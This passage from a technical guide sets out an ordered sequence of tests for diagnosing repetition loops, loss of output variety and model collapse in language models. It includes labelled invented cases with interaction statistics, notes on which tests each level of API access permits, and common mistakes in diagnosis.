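- Run a loop detector on each output, and inspect those that reached the token limit before including them.
- Store the same record with each text as for a diagnostic test. According to vLLM's *Reproducibility* guide, results repeat only on the same hardware and the same version of vLLM.
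- Label generated text, so that later developers do not have to rely on detectors. A detector can still help if the labels are missing. When half of the available text was human, Drayson and colleagues used one to select probable human texts more often, which prevented the decline in both models.
- After training, generate text from the old and new weights with both the production settings and separate seeds. If the new weights produce a phrase or a loop under both settings and the old weights do not, remove the affected texts and train again from the old weights.

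## The tests in order, with a worked case

A decoding fault can end up in the weights, but most faults never do, and an engineer who checks the weights first may retrain a model that only needed a different setting. The table therefore starts with the tests that take the least effort and are easiest to undo. If the result in the third column does not appear, the engineer moves on to the next test.

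| Test | Held fixed | Result to look for | Next step if it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeat the failing requests many times | Everything | The fault does not come back | Collect more cases before changing anything |
| 2. Score loops, sameness across answers and rare content separately | Everything | One score is clearly worse than before | Use that score in every later test |
| 3. Print the tokens and settings that reached the model | Weights, original request | Text is missing, or a setting differs from the request | Correct it and repeat test 1 |
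| 4. Compare log-probabilities with a reference program | Weights, tokens | Differences well beyond rounding | Repair the serving software and repeat test 1 |
| 5. Give each request its own seed, turn off truncation and penalties, and set the temperature to 1, one change at a time | Weights, context | The fault becomes rarer | For a loop, calculate its survival; then go on to test 6 |
| 6. Ask in a fresh, short context | Weights, sampler | The fault becomes rarer | Restore the old context piece by piece |
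| 7. Bring back the previous weights | Context, sampler | The fault becomes rarer | Go on to test 8 |
| 8. Cross the old and new weights with the old and new sampler | Context | The new pair is worse than the separate effects predict | Revert the cheaper part, then cross both with the context |
| 9. Run the checkpoint from each training stage | Prompts, sampler | Variety among good answers falls at one stage | Examine that stage's data |
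| 10. Score common and rare human text | Text, scoring method | The base model is worse than its predecessor, mainly on rare text | Go on to test 11 |
| 11. Check the training records and train a sibling on human text | Design, amount of data, schedule | The sibling keeps the rare content | Restore human text to the training data |

Tests 3 and 4 come early because a server fault could distort every later result. The order of tests 5 and 6 matters less, but if the problem appears only in long conversations, it makes sense to try a fresh context first.

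If users are suffering, the quickest fix is to roll back the whole update. The engineers should keep a copy of the faulty version running elsewhere, because a full rollback reverses every change at once and leaves them no faulty version to test.

### A loop rate that jumps after an update

This case and its numbers are invented. A company runs a customer-support assistant on its own servers. One update replaces both the weights and the sampler settings, and the share of replies with a loop rises from 2% to 21%. The engineers run the first four tests and find no fault in the software. They then run all four combinations of old and new weights and settings on the same 500 saved requests, with one reply to each request.

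| | Old sampler | New sampler |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 2% (10 loops) | 3% (15 loops) |
| New weights | 4% (20 loops) | 21% (105 loops) |

By themselves, the new weights add 2 points and the new sampler adds 1. If these effects simply added up, the updated system would loop in 5% of replies. It loops in 21%, so 16 points come from the combination:

21 − 4 − 3 + 2 = 16

The standard error of this figure combines the uncertainty of all four cells. With p as the loop rate in each cell and n = 500, it is

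SE = √(Σ p(1 − p)/n) = 0.022, or 2.2 points

The 95% confidence interval is about 12 to 20 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The separate effects are much less certain. Their standard errors are about 1 point each, and either effect could be zero.

With only 50 replies per cell, the result would be far less clear, with an interval from about 2 to 30 points. Repeated requests also weaken the evidence. If the 500 replies came from only 20 requests, and replies to the same request had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error would rise to about 4 points.

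Suppose one engineer restores only the old sampler. Loops fall from 21% to 4%, which removes 17 of the 19 extra points, so the engineer blames the new sampler for 89% of the problem. A colleague restores only the old weights, sees loops fall to 3%, and blames the new weights for 95%. The two shares add up to 184% because both engineers counted the 16 points that occur only when the new sampler and new weights are combined. Either repair works because neither new part does much harm alone. Testing each part separately before the release would have understated the problem, since both would probably have passed.

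A locked loop could produce this pattern. Perhaps the old sampler used top-p at 0.95 and the new one uses 0.9, and the least probable token in a typical loop has a probability of 0.88 with the old weights and 0.93 with the new. Only the new weights with the new sampler put that token above the top-p threshold. The engineers can check this by calculating loop survival for some of the 105 looping replies.

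### Effects that multiply

The pruning results from Lee and colleagues fit the same four-way layout. Removing parts of each layer raised the looping rate from 5.9% to 12.4%, greedy decoding alone raised it to 26.6%, and the two together raised it to 63.1%. Adding the separate effects predicts 33.1%, which would attribute the other 30 points to the interaction between pruning and greedy decoding, though other ways of predicting the combined rate are also reasonable.

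But a long loop requires the model to enter a loop and stay in it, so the two probabilities multiply. If one change doubles the chance of entering and another quadruples the chance of staying, long loops become eight times as common, even if neither change affects the other. In Lee and colleagues' results, pruning multiplied the looping rate by 2.1 under sampling, and greedy decoding multiplied it by 4.5 in the original model. Together, these factors predict a looping rate of 55.9% when both changes are made, so multiplication accounts for most of the 30 points.

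In the invented case, the new weights double the loop rate and the new sampler multiplies it by 1.5, so the combined rate would be 6% if the effects simply multiplied. The observed rate is 3.5 times that, with a wide 95% interval of 1.4 to 8.7 because the original system produced only ten loops. The engineers can therefore be confident that the new weights and sampler together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects, but they can be less sure how far the harm exceeds simple multiplication.

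### Adding the context to the comparison

The company's saved requests include long conversation histories. To test whether these matter, the engineers repeat all four runs with a short, fresh message that contains the necessary facts.

| | Full history | Short context |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights, old sampler | 2% | 1% |
| New weights, old sampler | 4% | 2% |
| Old weights, new sampler | 3% | 2% |
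| New weights, new sampler | 21% | 4% |

In the short context, the separate effects predict a rate of 3%, and the observed rate is 4%. The excess from combining the weights and sampler is therefore 1 point, compared with 16 points in the full history. This 15-point difference has a standard error of 2.6, so most of the excess also depends on the history.

The engineers then keep the new weights and sampler and edit the history. Replacing it with neutral text of the same length lowers the loop rate to 5%, so length alone does not cause the loops. Each of the assistant's earlier replies ends with the same two-sentence offer of further help, and most of the loops repeat that offer. Removing only those sentences lowers the rate to 6%.

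The loops therefore occur only when the history contains repeated text, the model's weights make it quick to copy that text, and the sampler makes copying hard to stop. The company can restore the old top-p setting immediately, remove the repeated offer in its next release, and leave retraining for later. In Liu and Han's seed study, a real case with a similar structure, diversity fell rapidly only when the random draws were both shared and repeated.

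### Two failures without loops

The next two cases are also invented. A magazine asks an assistant for 16 story ideas on each of 100 themes. None of the answers loops, and 90% of their 4-grams are distinct, but nearly every story is about an old craftsman teaching an apprentice. The average embedding distance is only 0.20. New conversations and separate seeds make no difference.

In the developer's checkpoints, the distance is 0.52 for the base model, 0.24 after SFT and 0.20 after DPO, so 88% of the loss of variety occurred during SFT. When the editors ask for a story without a craftsman or an apprentice, the assistant writes a good one, so the diagnosis is mode collapse with a narrow default. The phrase count alone would have looked normal, as it would have for the creative writing that Karouzos and colleagues studied.

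In the other case, a wildlife charity's new model answers 96% of questions about common birds correctly but only 38% of those about rare ones. The previous model scored 95% and 61%. The wrong answers differ from one another, so a diversity score does not reveal the problem. The new base checkpoint already has this weakness, which rules out post-training as the cause.

The training records show that the developer replaced half of the human text with the predecessor's output. A sibling trained on the original human text scores 60% on rare birds, which supports a diagnosis of model collapse. Without the sibling, the charity would know that the model did worse on rare birds than its predecessor, but it could not attribute the difference to the generated text.

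Pasting an encyclopedia entry into the prompt raises the score on rare birds to 93% by supplying knowledge that the weights lack. The lower score without the entry is not a context failure, because the original context contained nothing harmful.

### What each level of access allows

| Access | Available tests | Verdicts it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, software, checkpoints and training records | All | Any of the failures, including the training stage or data responsible |
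| Text and log-probabilities from an API | 1, 2 and 6, and any sampler changes that the service allows | Loops, sameness and context failure; whether the repeated tokens are nearly certain; whether the service has changed |
| Text from an API | 1, 2 and 6 | Loops, sameness and context failure; sometimes whether the service has changed |

Someone who downloads only the finished weights of an open model can test the software, sampler and context thoroughly, but cannot tell which training stage caused the problem. Diagnosing model collapse also requires training records and a suitable comparison model.

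Log-probabilities are very sensitive to changes in a model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent a service the single letter "x" and recorded the log-probabilities of the most likely first tokens. They averaged these for each token and compared the averages at two times. If three tokens' averages moved by 0.02, 0.05 and 0.11, the score would be the mean change, 0.06. To check whether a score could be noise, they mixed the two sets of responses, split them at random many times, and counted how often the difference was at least as large as the original score.

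This method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. But a new GPU, a new system prompt or new weights can each change the score, and the test does not show which one did. Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned log-probabilities.

Text alone can also show that a model has changed. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, looked for prompts whose two most likely first tokens were almost tied. Near temperature zero, the service may return either token, but a tiny change in the model can break the tie. They found these prompts by sending random inputs three times each and keeping those that got different answers. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most commercial services they tested. This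 test also detects a change without identifying its source.

Some leading services no longer allow the settings that these tests need. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and log-probability settings unless reasoning effort is "none", which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells them to omit temperature, top-p and top-k. Both Claude models also reject requests that supply the beginning of the reply, so a user cannot cut a loop after its third copy and have the model continue from there.

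Users of these models can still repeat a request, compare many answers and replace the context. They may find a habit the developer already knows about. For example, OpenAI's guide warns that GPT-6 Astra may repeat phrases across sessions. A user who sees this can report sameness across conversations, but cannot tell whether post-training, earlier training or a hidden instruction caused it.

### Common errors of diagnosis

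A user can easily change more than one thing at once without noticing. For example, they might move a conversation from Claude Fable 5.2 to Claude Opus 5.5 to compare their weights. According to Anthropic's guide, Opus cannot read Fable's saved reasoning, so the service drops it and processes the request without an error. Opus also has a lower default reasoning effort, so the switch changes the context and effort as well as the weights.

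Editing the context can cause a similar problem. If a user changes an earlier message and sends back the reasoning that followed it, Fable 5.2 returns an error by default. Removing that reasoning avoids the error but adds a second change, so a fair comparison leaves it out of the unedited version too. An engineer who replays a customer's conversation from an unlinked account also loses the saved reasoning, but by default gets no error.

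The mix of requests can change between two measurements. Chen and Wang found that Qwen3-4B, with default settings, looped in none of its responses to prose prompts but in 21% of its responses to structured prompts. At these rates, if structured requests grew from 10% to 60% of a service's traffic, its overall loop rate would rise from about 2% to 13% with no change to the system. Running both versions of the system on the same saved requests keeps changes in traffic from affecting the comparison.

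One output is seldom enough to judge a model. A system that loops in 21% of replies has a 49% chance of giving three normal replies in a row. One attempt can also hide how useful a model's variety is. On HumanEval, Karouzos and colleagues' Think model solved 87.7% of problems on the first attempt and the Instruct model 81.2%, but with 16 attempts, Think solved 95.7% and Instruct 98.2%.

Several outputs can also agree and still be wrong. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the models' answers in Karouzos and colleagues' study tended to agree on the misconception. For every model, taking the most frequent of 16 answers was less accurate than using a single greedy answer.

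A successful fix is another common source of false confidence about the cause. Raising the temperature, which Pipis and colleagues call a stopgap, can stop a loop without correcting the learning errors. Conversely, changing the weights can prevent a failure triggered by examples in the prompt. Rostami found that image-reading models lost accuracy when the prompt included labeled examples. Removing the examples avoids the loss, but training a small addition to the weights also made one model resistant to it. On a set of images not used in that training, the model's accuracy with 16 examples rose from chance level to 71%.

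People often call any repetition "model collapse". But a support assistant that repeats its closing line may have a sampler fault, and an agent that repeats a search may have lost the record of the previous one. A team that mistakes either fault for model collapse could spend months replacing its training data, then release a new model with the same fault.
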